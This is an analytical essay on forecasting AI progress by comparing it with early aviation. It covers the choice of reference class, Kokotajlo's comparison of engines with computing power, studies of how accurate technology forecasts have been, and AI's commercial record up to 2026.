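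A forecaster who wants to use the grid should first say what AI is meant to do. AlexNet is a reasonable starting point for a forecast about image-recognition software but a poor one for a forecast about AGI, which on many people's definitions has not had its first working demonstration. On those definitions, there is no start date to count from, so the comparison with aviation can't give a date for AGI.

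### Choosing what to measure

The end point depends on which part of aviation's progress a writer thinks is important. The San Mateo Daily Journal column on the Wrights is about speed. Airliners fly about as fast now as they did 65 years ago, so the columnist suspects AI will also have one big advance followed by small ones. He thinks the big advance was ChatGPT, and that AI's equivalent of the jet age may take a few decades or longer.

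The forum post also compares ChatGPT to the Flyer, but concludes almost the opposite, that AI will change the world at least as much as aeroplanes did. Its author looked at what people used aeroplanes for. Both writers describe aviation correctly, but speed is a poor measure of economic importance. US airline revenue reached 1 per cent of GDP about twenty years after airliners stopped getting faster.

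Aircraft production boomed in wartime and collapsed afterwards, so the choice of period matters as much as the choice of measure. A forecaster can avoid picking a flattering measure or period by naming both before looking at the figures, but few people who mention the Wrights in an essay on AI are trying to forecast that carefully.

### Choosing the analogy last

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks is unusually open about how he came to compare AI with flight. When researchers are surveyed about when human-level AI will arrive, he usually predicts that it will take ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person. He admits, "I started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works".

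In Brooks's version, AI research from 1956 onwards is like the balloons, tethered kites and gliders that first got people into the air. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is like the engine that was light and powerful enough for aeroplanes. Brooks expects this kind of AI to have an enormous economic and political impact, as aeroplanes did. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Engineers could improve aeroplanes for a hundred years without getting there, because that requires rockets, which work on different principles.

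Brooks agrees with most of the argument from crude beginnings. He disagrees with people who expect AGI soon about whether present methods lead to it, and his Moon analogy illustrates his view without giving a reason for it. The history of flight is long enough to contain an episode that fits almost any belief about AI. If Brooks could have found a fitting episode whether or not he was right, then finding one has a likelihood ratio of about one, and readers should ignore the analogy and look at his reasons.

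His main reason is that nobody knows how hard human-level AI will be. If the Earth were twice as wide at the same density, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit. Two hundred years ago, he argues, nobody could have shown convincingly whether such rockets would reach the Moon. This is a good argument for uncertainty but a weak one for his conclusion that human-level AI will stay out of reach for "a long, long time", because someone who knew that little about rockets could not have ruled out an early success either.

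Brooks's analogy also affects the dates. If AI research in 1956 corresponds to ballooning, the timeline for flight should start in 1783, with the first balloon passengers. The DC-3 followed 153 years later, so its AI equivalent would arrive in 2109.

A reader who commented on his essay objected that only empty space lies between the Earth and the Moon, whereas many useful inventions lie between present AI and a human mind. The reader proposed the synthesis of organic molecules as a better comparison. People once believed it required a vital force, and chemists then achieved it one molecule at a time. This may well be the better comparison, but the reader expected gradual progress and chose a history that fit that expectation.

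One critic on an online forum thought forecasting from historical analogies was hopeless. The critic argued that people can get any lesson they like from history by picking the technology, the period and the measure. If someone cites the Wrights to show that experts are too conservative, an opponent can ask what happened to the flying car. The critic would rather study the science of the new technology itself, much as Rob Bensinger would. Early measurements of atomic masses were a better guide to the power of nuclear weapons than the rate at which conventional explosives had improved.

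That advice is sound when such measurements exist, but AI has no agreed equivalent. The critic also overstates the conflict between the two examples. The Wrights' success is evidence that experts can be too pessimistic, and the missing flying car is evidence that enthusiasts can be too optimistic. A forecaster can accept both conclusions but still needs to know how often each mistake happens.

### The dispute over the right reference class

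Forecasters take the outside view when they set aside the details of a case and start from the record of similar ones. Yudkowsky complains, in a passage quoted in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, that everyone who does this "seems to come up with a different reference class and a different answer". People usually call the resulting argument "reference class tennis". *The Outside View isn't magic* describes one side insisting that an example belongs in the class and the other denying it.

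In a debate about AI, one person might cite breakthroughs that experts wrongly thought were distant, such as flight and the atomic bomb. Another might cite technologies that enthusiasts kept promising, such as household electricity too cheap to meter. A third might choose general-purpose technologies, which succeeded but took decades to raise productivity. AI has something in common with all of these, so nobody has to concede the argument.

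Yudkowsky suggested in a comment on another forum that a forecaster is drawing an analogy, and should not call it an outside view, if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. Predicting when you will finish this year's Christmas shopping from the dates in earlier years easily passes this test. The test cannot be applied to a comparison of AI with the Wrights' aeroplane alone, because a class of one has no differences between members.

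Adding electricity, computers and steamships to the reference class makes it easier to argue that AI belongs in it, since these technologies have so little in common. But such a varied class gives a vague answer. In Comin and Hobijn's data, which cover technologies as different as railways and the internet, the standard deviation of the adoption lags was larger than the median lag. A narrower class, such as business software since 1980, would probably give a more precise answer, but more people would deny that AI belongs in it. So the dispute partly reflects a trade-off between precision and relevance, and would remain even if everyone argued in good faith.

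It helps to decide which cases belong in a reference class before looking up their outcomes. AI Impacts partly did this in its study of sudden jumps, though it picked trends that looked likely to contain them. A forecaster can also work out the answer for every class that someone has seriously proposed. If the answers agree, the choice of class does not matter much, and if they are decades apart, the forecast should cover that whole range.

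### What one success can refute

Defenders of the Wright comparison can rightly reply to Sagan that a single success is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, however many other attempts fail. Simon Newcomb had thought that flight would require a new metal or a new force, but by 1905 the Wrights were flying with spruce, cloth and a petrol engine.

A single counterexample, such as Bohr's doubts about the atomic bomb, is also enough to refute the claim that leading specialists always know when a breakthrough in their field is near.

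This supports a modest version of the argument from misjudged distance, in which an expert can confidently dismiss something and be wrong even a few years before it happens. It does not support Yudkowsky's claim that this happens "very often", because even if experts' dismissals were right 199 times out of 200, the remaining case would still make an excellent story. The Flyer also does not refute the claim that machines will never reason as people do, since only a machine that reasons that way could refute it.

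The Wright brothers example adds little once nobody claims that the invention is impossible. Evans describes two opposite fallacies, saying that an invention looks like a toy and replying that people always say that, and neither has predictive value. He wants both a roadmap and a theory of why people will change their behaviour to use the invention.

### Experimenters who did not know the outcome

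Another reply is to choose the case without hindsight. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have used the Wrights as a reference class, because nobody knew that they would succeed. A forum commenter proposed instead using the Society for the Encouragement of Aerial Locomotion by means of Heavier-than-Air Machines, which enthusiasts founded in 1863. People joined because of what they were trying to build, so the membership includes those who failed. In principle, a historian could collect the members' predictions and score them. The commenter did not know what the members had predicted, but anyone who joined in 1863 and expected success within twenty years was too optimistic by at least twenty years.

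The inventor Hiram Maxim was one such experimenter. According to an essay by Evans, Maxim said that by the late nineteenth century he had everything about flight working except the engine. He could not build a steam engine that was powerful enough for its weight, and he had no way to predict when the internal combustion engine would arrive. He was probably wrong that only the engine was missing, since European builders with petrol engines still struggled with control until 1908. A reference class that includes Maxim and Langley as well as the Wrights gives a more realistic idea of how serious, well-informed attempts at flight usually ended.

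People who join a society for flying machines already believe such machines can be built, just as people who doubt that AGI is near are less likely to work at a company trying to build it. Forecasts from the society's members and the company's employees will therefore tend to be too early. Engineers outside the field are less committed to it, but most of them have thought about the problem much less.

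The choice of society also depends on hindsight. A writer today picks a club for aeroplanes rather than one for perpetual motion, knowing that aeroplanes worked. The commenter saw this problem and suggested including groups of futurists who were interested in many technologies. That would be fairer but much more work.

Evans's roadmap test also relies on what people knew at the time, so the Rocket Belt could be dismissed without hindsight. The test is less useful for predicting dates. He says that early pocket computers such as Apple's Newton had a kind of roadmap, because chips were sure to improve, but that the roadmap amounted to forgetting about the idea for twenty years. His doubts about self-driving cars also show that a judgement made without hindsight can still be wrong.

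The argument from misjudged distance lacks a frequency, which the class of serious experimenters could supply. A historian would ask how often people working on a hard problem said it was decades away when it was about to be solved, and how often they said so correctly. For the argument from unnoticed success, the relevant class is everyone who claimed to have already done the impossible thing. The US War Department had roughly that in its files of letters from inventors of flying machines. If the files held 49 earlier claims, all of them false, the Wrights' letter made the base rate one in fifty. Even a 2 per cent chance of a working aeroplane would have justified sending an officer to Dayton to question the neighbours.

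## When an analogy carries information, and how accurate forecasts by analogy have been

A past case, even a fairly chosen one, helps forecast AI only if the two share a mechanism, meaning a cause that decided the past outcome and has similar effects in AI. Newspapers had little effect on how soon an airliner could cover its costs, so the fact that most of them ignored the Wrights, as many people now dismiss AI, doesn't help predict when AI will matter.

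One way to test an analogy is to imagine that the historical case had turned out differently and see whether the forecast should change. If The New York Times had put Kitty Hawk on its front page, nobody would have a reason to change a forecast about AI and productivity, so the likeness between the two stories is superficial.

### Small machines and large ones

The Wrights themselves relied on an analogy when they tested small wings in a wind tunnel and used the results to design full-size ones. The analogy worked because air lifts small and large wings of the same shape in much the same way.

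Langley also reasoned from small machines. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly*, his steam-powered models of 1896 were about 16 feet long, and one flew 4,200 feet. He was convinced that a copy big enough to carry a man would fly too. The museum page *Langley Aerodrome A* calls this a grave error, because the models' aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a full-size machine.

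The structural problem is partly geometry. Suppose a builder starts from a quarter-size model, like the one Langley tested in the summer of 1903, and makes every part four times as long, wide and thick. Weight grows with volume, but the strength of a strut grows only with the area of its cross-section:

weight: 4³ = 64 times as much

cross-section: 4² = 16 times as much

If a model aircraft is enlarged four times in every dimension, each square inch of its struts bears four times the load, so a design that was comfortably strong as a model can break at the larger size. The wings have 16 times the area but must lift 64 times the weight. Since lift increases with the square of speed, the larger aircraft also has to fly twice as fast.

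A small model can help engineers find the best shape for a wing but still be unreliable for predicting whether the full-size wing will snap. Comparisons between technologies are limited in the same way, so flight might be a good guide to some questions about AI but not others.

### Kokotajlo's comparison of engines and computing power

Most people who compare AI with the Wrights' aeroplane don't explain why the two should develop in similar ways. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed an explanation in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He argues that flight was held back mainly by a lack of engines with enough power for their weight, and that advanced AI may be held back mainly by a lack of computing power.

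He presents this as a debate between two invented characters, Shorty, who expects advanced AI soon, and Longs, who doesn't. In the late nineteenth century, Shorty would have predicted that flying machines would become possible once engines matched bird muscles in power for their weight, and that working out the details would take no more than a few years. Shorty makes the same prediction about AI once people can train a neural network the size of a human brain for the length of a human lifetime. The largest network in 2021 was about a thousandth the size of a human brain. Longs replies that nobody knows how brains learn so much from so little data, but in the 1890s nobody knew how birds soared without flapping or steered without crashing, either.

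Kokotajlo's research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected data on the power and weight of historical engines, focusing on those built before 1910, and graphed their power-to-weight ratio over time alongside that of bird muscle. Engines improved steadily, and the first aeroplanes flew at about the time engines reached the level of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

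Kokotajlo lists gaps in the data. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, though those for the two best steam engines on the graph do not. The bar for bird muscle comes from one species. Kokotajlo thinks the graph would look much the same if the true figure for birds were twice or half as high, which is plausible given how much engines had improved. When Octave Chanute introduced Wilbur Wright's *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), a lecture to engineers in Chicago, he recalled that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, and a locomotive 200.

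Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable before he looked up any engines, which makes the match more impressive than if he had searched many measures for one that fitted. But he already knew when people first flew, so his guess was much easier than a forecast made in 1890 would have been.

The graph is secondary to his reply to people who think advanced AI must be far off because the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. He argues that evolution would have produced such a brain even if a simple network ten times its size could do the same work. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth even harder, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more time to eat the child. The brain's complexity is therefore about as likely whether advanced AI is easy or hard to build, so its likelihood ratio is close to one and it should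 barely change a forecast.

Kokotajlo accepts arguments that name an ability AI must have and explain why engineers won't produce it soon. For example, one could argue that AI cannot run companies or design new chips until it learns from as little data as people do, that researchers have failed to achieve this for decades, and that making networks larger improves their data efficiency too slowly to reach that level. He calls this a good argument but was not persuaded, partly because he had made up its factual claims for illustration and had not checked them. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible but wrong argument about the energy efficiency of flying machines, or about controlling them.

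He describes birds and aeroplanes as weak evidence that advanced AI will arrive when training reaches the scale of a human brain and lifetime. He would like someone to study other attempts to build things that nature had already produced. If flight proved typical, he would take that as strong evidence that advanced AI is near.

### Langley's engine

Langley's failure is the obvious objection. His assistant Charles Manly wrote in March 1903 that the engine for the full-size machine weighed 120 pounds and had produced 52 horsepower in a test. The engineer Leonard Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971), lists the Wrights' first engine at 140 to 180 pounds. He also reports Orville's later calculation that it delivered about 12 horsepower at Kitty Hawk. The weight per horsepower was therefore:

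Langley: 120 ÷ 52 ≈ 2.3 pounds

The Wrights: between 140 ÷ 12 ≈ 11.7 pounds and 180 ÷ 12 = 15 pounds

Langley's engine produced at least five times as much power per pound as the Wrights' engine. The comparison is rough because recorded weights sometimes included accessories, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. According to a museum text on Google Arts & Culture, Langley's engine weighed 2.4 pounds per horsepower, and no engine in the world did better until 1906.

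Kokotajlo found that the Wrights' engine had a power-to-weight ratio close to that of bird muscle. Langley's engine had a much higher ratio, but his machine still fell into the Potomac twice, and its wings snapped on the second attempt.

A light engine was clearly not enough, but Langley's crashes don't show that control was the hardest problem, because his machine broke before anyone could find out whether a pilot could steer it. How the Wrights spent their time is better evidence. They experimented with gliders for three years before starting on an engine shortly before Christmas 1902, and they had it running in about two months. In the 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright divided the difficulties of flight into building the wings, supplying the power, and balancing and steering the machine in the air. Hobbs writes that the brothers had correctly identified control as the basic problem and thought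 the engine secondary.

Wilbur had told the engineers in 1901 that suitable engines were entirely feasible. Several builders had already made motors that weighed 9 pounds per horsepower, half the weight per horsepower he thought a flying machine could carry. The engine that flew in 1903 was heavier for its power than those motors. But according to *1903 Engine*, the brothers wanted at least 8 horsepower from no more than 200 pounds and found nothing like that on the car market.

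Wilbur's and Chanute's figures give a rough date for when engines became good enough. A fall from 60 pounds per horsepower in about 1886 to 9 pounds in 1901 is a halving every five and a half years:

15 ÷ log₂(60 ÷ 9) ≈ 5.5

At that rate, the best engines would have reached Wilbur's limit of 18 pounds in about 1896, seven years before Kitty Hawk. The calculation uses only two figures, for different kinds of engine, so it is weak evidence.

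It still fits Kokotajlo's argument better than Langley's crashes do. Seven years is somewhat longer than Shorty's "few years", but someone who extrapolated only engine progress from 1886 would have expected aeroplanes around the turn of the century and been nearly right. Langley and the Wrights were also ready to attempt flight within ten weeks of each other in 1903, which fits the idea that better engines had recently made flight feasible for several teams.

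An aeroplane needed both a light engine and a means of control, so whichever came later set the date. The Wrights worked out control on gliders, without an engine. If somebody had done so in 1880, the date would have depended on engines, and Kokotajlo's graph would have been an excellent guide to it. But engines were probably ready before control was. If advanced AI also needs several things, the year when computing power becomes sufficient may be only the earliest possible date, and a single missing idea could delay AI well beyond it.

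Kokotajlo replies that extra power makes the other problems easier. He says engineers with engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight could have succeeded with very crude designs, although Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with a better engine. His example was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip, a small propeller for steering and a low centre of gravity. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity would not keep it steady, so the example underestimated the problem of control, which it was meant to show that power could make up for.

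The early French aeroplanes are a better test of his reply, and they only partly support it. The Smithsonian Institution claimed in 1911 that a French aviator had flown nearly 500 feet in August 1907 in a machine of essentially Langley's design. The Smithsonian had Langley's reputation to protect, but even if the claim is true, the flight came almost two years after Wilbur had circled Huffman Prairie for 24 miles. More power could get a machine off the ground without giving the pilot much control over it.

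### Whether matching nature is a threshold

An aircraft can fly even if its power source produces much less power for its weight than bird muscle does. Kokotajlo estimates that the muscles of fit people produce about a tenth as much power for their weight as those of birds, yet a person has pedalled an aircraft, the Gossamer Albatross, across the English Channel. Light materials and efficient wings made up for the lack of power. Similarly, good training methods might produce advanced AI with less computation than a brain performs in a lifetime, while poor methods might need far more.

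A forecaster could also have compared machines with birds on energy efficiency. AI Impacts has done this by comparing how far animals and aircraft carry a given weight per unit of energy. Kokotajlo points out that aeroplanes are useful despite being far less energy-efficient than birds. Someone in 1890 who expected flight only when machines matched birds in efficiency would have been badly wrong.

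Nuclear fusion illustrates the opposite mistake. Physicists have for decades been able to heat gas well beyond the temperature at the centre of the Sun, so if temperature were the key variable, fusion power should have arrived long ago. Controlling the hot gas has proved much harder, and fusion still does not supply homes with electricity. Another reason for caution is that flight may be easier to copy than human-level intelligence. Insects, birds, bats and pterosaurs evolved flight separately, whereas human-level intelligence evolved only once.

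Kokotajlo's comparison still carries more information than the usual Wright story, because his guess would have been wrong if engines had matched bird muscle in 1850 or 1950. But the mechanism applies to AI only if more computation makes the remaining problems easier, as he thinks more engine power did for flight. His evidence for this is that larger neural networks have performed better. The history of aeroplanes gives little reason to change their mind to someone who doubts that this improvement will continue.

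### Structured analogies

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked two groups of experts to predict the decisions people would make in eight conflicts. One group used their ordinary judgement, and the other followed a procedure for drawing analogies with past cases.

An earlier version, Green and Armstrong (2004), lists the steps. Each expert writes down as many similar past cases as they can, rates how similar each is to the present one, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present case. An administrator, rather than the expert, turns these answers into a forecast, for instance by taking the outcome of the case rated most similar.

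Suppose a union is threatening to strike, and either side could give in or the two could compromise. An expert recalls three past disputes and rates how similar each is to this one, out of 10. The dispute that ended in compromise gets an 8, and the two that the employer won get a 5 and a 3. The administrator predicts a compromise because the case rated most similar ended that way. The expert may strongly feel that the employer will win, but that feeling affects the forecast only through the cases and the ratings.

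Experts who used their own judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time, which means about a fifth fewer errors. Experts did not become more accurate by working together.

Accuracy rose to 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. This is encouraging, but these experts may already have known more about such conflicts, in which case the method explains only part of the improvement.

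The study was about conflicts rather than technologies, so its 46 per cent figure cannot be carried over to a forecast that AI will reach some milestone in 2035. An expert on industrial disputes may have lived through dozens of them, but nobody has direct experience of a previous AGI, and few living forecasters remember how factories switched to electricity. A dispute can also end in only a few ways, while a milestone could be reached in any of many years. The method could still help someone choose among a few broad outcomes, such as whether AI firms will mostly sell to existing companies or replace them.

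The procedure is easier to adopt. Writing down several cases and rating them before deriving a forecast makes it harder to choose an analogy to fit a belief, which Rodney Brooks admitted doing. Someone who can think only of the Wright brothers would at least notice that they are relying on a single case.

### How well people have forecast technology

Reviews of technology forecasts cover much longer periods but don't isolate the effect of using analogies. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel of technologists and futurists judged 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967. Fye and colleagues (2013) examined what makes technology forecasts more or less accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scores predictions from the 1990s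 about warfare in 2020. It also summarises the earlier reviews, including one by Parente and Anderson-Parente of predictions about mental health care.

| Review | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 | 33 | Panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50%, but about 80% for computers and communications |
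| Fye and colleagues | Technology events with a stated year | 1–10 | Event came close to the stated year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events with a stated year | 11 or more | Event came close to the stated year | 14% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 scenarios, forecast in 1981 | 30 | Scenario occurred or failed to occur, as predicted | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, forecast in the 1990s | 20–30 | A working version existed by 2020 | 76% |

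The success rates for forecasts more than ten years ahead range from 14 to 76 per cent, largely because the reviewers asked different questions. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the stated year. A forecast made in 1995 about 2020 is therefore allowed seven and a half years either way, from mid-2012 to mid-2027. If the technology appeared in 2005, the forecast would fail this test but pass Kott and Perconti's. If it appeared in 2025, the results would be reversed.

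Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected forecasts from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in the fields they knew, mostly as zero or one, though they could give partial scores. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had tested and demonstrated a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also judged that 72 of the 81 forecasts, or 89 per cent, had pointed to promising directions for research.

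Kott and Perconti's test favored the forecasters in several ways. They left out predictions that were too vague to score, which is reasonable but probably removed some poor ones. They ignored technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, an omission they call a profound limitation. They also reported no comparison with a simpler forecasting method. Nearly all the predictions were that something would exist, so someone who answered "yes" to every proposed weapon might have scored about as well. But they also made the forecasts harder to satisfy by removing caveats, changing claims that something might be possible into claims that it would be available.

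The 72 per cent for mental health care comes from a better-balanced test, in which nine scenarios were predicted to happen and nine were predicted not to. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5 per cent of the time, so the predictions probably reflected some skill, though 18 are too few to measure it precisely.

Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about sensors, communications, command systems and cyber warfare scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles scored 0.65. Albright had found a similar advantage for computers and communications. He suggested that people in 1967 could already see computing getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and only had to assume that the trend would continue.

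More recent evidence is thin. In a 2025 note for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti again put the accuracy of military technology forecasts at 76 per cent or better. They recommend using such forecasts to plan research, which is sensible because a laboratory that backs ten promising technologies can tolerate being wrong about the dates of several.

Writers who have checked the past predictions of individual futurists disagree about how accurate they were. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky commissioned a check of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and thought the results good enough to reject the idea that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Later that year the programmer Dan Luu reviewed a group that included Ray Kurzweil and concluded that most famous futurists had been wrong far more often than right. He thought people with detailed knowledge of a subject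 did better than those who applied one big idea to everything. That criticism applies to anyone who uses the Wright brothers to settle every question about new technology. The two reviews covered different people and the scoring involved a lot of judgement, so neither gives a success rate that a forecaster could apply to AI.

### Dating an AI milestone

Fye and colleagues found that experts' forecasts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, but that quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate dates. An AI researcher may therefore be good at predicting whether a machine will be able to do a certain job but poor at predicting when. Yudkowsky makes a stronger version of this point in his complaint about experts who say "decades".

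Suppose a forecaster in 2026 predicts that AI will pass a particular test in 2041. Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a success if the event came within four and a half years of that date. About one in seven of the long forecasts they studied succeeded. The rate for AI could be higher or lower, but a forecaster who gives a range that narrow should have a specific reason to expect a better result.

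They also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, so the general record gives no reason to make every long-range date earlier. Forecasts about AI in the early 2020s often did put events too late, but any correction for this should be based on the errors in those forecasts.

The 76 per cent from the military study applies best to a claim such as "by 2040, somebody will have demonstrated a robot that can repair a car", and not to the claim that robots will by then do half of all car repairs. Kott and Perconti chose not to score adoption because it depends on wars, markets and competition as well as on the technology. For AI, those factors account for much of the gap between a first working demonstration and economic significance.

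One project, TechCast, did try to date adoption by asking experts when a technology would reach 30 per cent adoption in industrialised countries. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, its forecasts for ten years ahead were off on average by between one year early and three years late. That would be remarkably accurate, but TechCast ran the test itself and seems to have relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30 per cent. The test also covered only technologies that experts could already describe and count.

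AI is an information technology, and it is reasonable to group forecasts of a narrow AI milestone on a measured trend, such as the cost of transcribing an hour of speech, with the forecasts that scored 0.87. It is less reasonable to group AGI forecasts with them, because the successful military forecasts were about particular systems, and an assessor could check whether each one existed. A forecaster can extend the trend in computing power with some confidence, as Shorty could have done with engines in 1886. To get a date for AGI from that trend, the forecaster also has to know how much computing power is enough and whether anything else is missing.

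## How AI's record up to 2026 fits the comparison

Where AI stands on the four dates depends on what we count as the achievement. The table uses two achievements. One is Sloan's threshold, a single program that can do many language tasks without special training for each. The other is AGI.

| | Powered flight | One program for many language tasks | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working demonstration | December 1903 | May 2020 (GPT-3) | No agreed date |
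| Specialists accept it | 1904 to 1908, depending on the group | 2020 | They disagree |
| The public accepts it | 1908 | Early 2023 | No |
| Economically significant | 1914 to about 1979, depending on the measure | Yes by investment, not clearly by productivity | No |

The public took about two years and eight months to recognize what language models could do, somewhat more than half as long as it took with the Wrights' airplane.

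### From AlexNet to ChatGPT

Specialists noticed each of the usual candidates for AI's equivalent of the Wright Flyer almost at once. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in autumn 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Within about six months, Google had bought the small company its three creators had formed. The transformer paper came out in June 2017, and by the end of 2018 both OpenAI and Google had built language models based on its design. Few people outside the field heard of the transformer, just as few newspaper readers probably cared about the transistor when its announcement appeared on page 46.

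GPT-3 got more attention. The Guardian printed an essay by the model in September 2020, and a leading AI conference gave the GPT-3 paper a prize in December. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already complained in July that there was far too much hype and that the model still made silly mistakes, whereas Wilbur Wright never had to temper reporters' enthusiasm. But most people could not try GPT-3, because OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021.

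OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022. It gained a million users in five days and an estimated 100 million by the end of January. The model behind it was only a modest improvement on ones that OpenAI already sold to programmers. Similarly, Wilbur's first flight at Le Mans was much shorter than his best near Dayton. In both cases the public was convinced when it could see the technology for itself. This fits the history of the Wrights fairly well, though it suggests that lack of access delayed recognition more than stubborn disbelief did.

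By late 2026 AI had drawn wide public attention. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT and that they make up 8.5 per cent of its weekly users. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven worldwide. In November Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) partly attributes the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections to opposition to data centres.

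### What could still be unnoticed

The argument from unnoticed success can still hold if people have missed something more than a popular chatbot, and several executives say they have. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects statements by Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that the world has entered the singularity, a supposed turning point after which AI drives change faster than people can keep up with. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says humanity is only in its "foothills". Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, gave investors an exact date for its start, January 1, 2026.

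The Collisons' date is a good start, but it lacks a test that anyone could apply, which the Wrights' date had. Even the Collisons call the term fuzzy. Their evidence comes from new businesses on Stripe. Sign-ups rose 50 per cent in a year, and the typical new customer of 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the typical new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. These figures are striking if they hold up, but they come from a company that benefits from excitement about AI, and they cover only firms that chose to use Stripe. The figures could all be accurate even if no machine has passed a decisive point.

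Mathematics offers firmer tests. In October OpenAI published 722 papers on more than 370 open problems, written by a model it had not released. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site, reports that a mathematician at Anthropic believes he has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and that nobody has verified the proof. Specialists could take a long time to accept such results simply because checking is slow. That would be a recognition lag, but the public would know about the claims the whole time.

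Unreleased models could produce the kind of lag that secrecy caused for the first reactor. A laboratory may have a system for months before anyone outside can use it. Some systems are never sold to everyone. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted, although the public can use another version of the same underlying model.

The automation of AI research inside these companies would be harder still to see. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, repeats Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that its engineers merge into the company's software. It is tempting to read this as 80 per cent of the way to AI that builds its own successors. Some Anthropic researchers have warned against that reading, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much one gains by speeding up part of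 a process. Suppose writing code takes 40 per cent of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.6

Even if the code took no time, the factor would be only 1.7, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. The 40 per cent figure is invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real one. So an important change in how fast AI improves could be under way without outsiders knowing. But the companies have strong reasons to publicise such a change. The Wrights would not fly for a customer who had not signed a contract, whereas Anthropic spent the autumn describing its products to investors.

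### The comparison with February 2020

Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, made a different comparison in his essay *Something Big Is Happening* (February 2026). He asked readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were worrying about a virus overseas and nearly everyone else was carrying on as usual. He thought AI was at a similar point, because people who worked with the newest models had already seen their jobs change, while most others still thought the warnings were overblown.

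The comparison with Covid differs from the Wright story in what people missed. In February 2020, people knew the virus existed but failed to extrapolate its spread. If cases double every three days, 1,000 cases become about a million in a month, and a city that looks normal at the start of the month can run out of hospital beds before the end. Unlike the Wright story, the Covid comparison can therefore explain how a public that uses ChatGPT every week might still be unprepared for what comes next.

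The Covid comparison is less informative about timing. Epidemiologists could measure the virus's doubling time, and they knew that it grew because each infected person infected others. The virus also spread without anyone's consent, whereas a hospital that wants to use AI has to buy it, connect it to patients' records, train its staff and perhaps get a regulator's permission. The causes of the long delay before electricity had an impact had no equivalent in the pandemic.

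The Covid comparison also has a selection problem, because it picks an outbreak that did become a major pandemic. Health officials had worried about SARS in 2003 and bird flu soon after, and neither became a pandemic on the scale of 2020. Someone who panicked about every alarming outbreak this century would have been wrong several times before being right about Covid.

Shumer made the comparison with February 2020 nine months ago. Nine months after that February, governments across much of the world had closed schools and borders because of the virus. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, so the comparison has been a poor forecast of timing. It has held up better as a complaint that people weren't paying attention, because the AI companies' sales were about to grow much faster than a casual observer would have guessed.

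### What customers pay

Anthropic's registration documents give the best view of those sales.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 times the year before |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 11.9 times the year before |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 14 times the same half of 2025 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 12 times the same quarter of 2025 |

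The first four rows come from *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026), and the last comes from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). US rules require auditors to check the annual figures in an IPO filing, but not figures for part of a year, so the 2026 figures may be unaudited.

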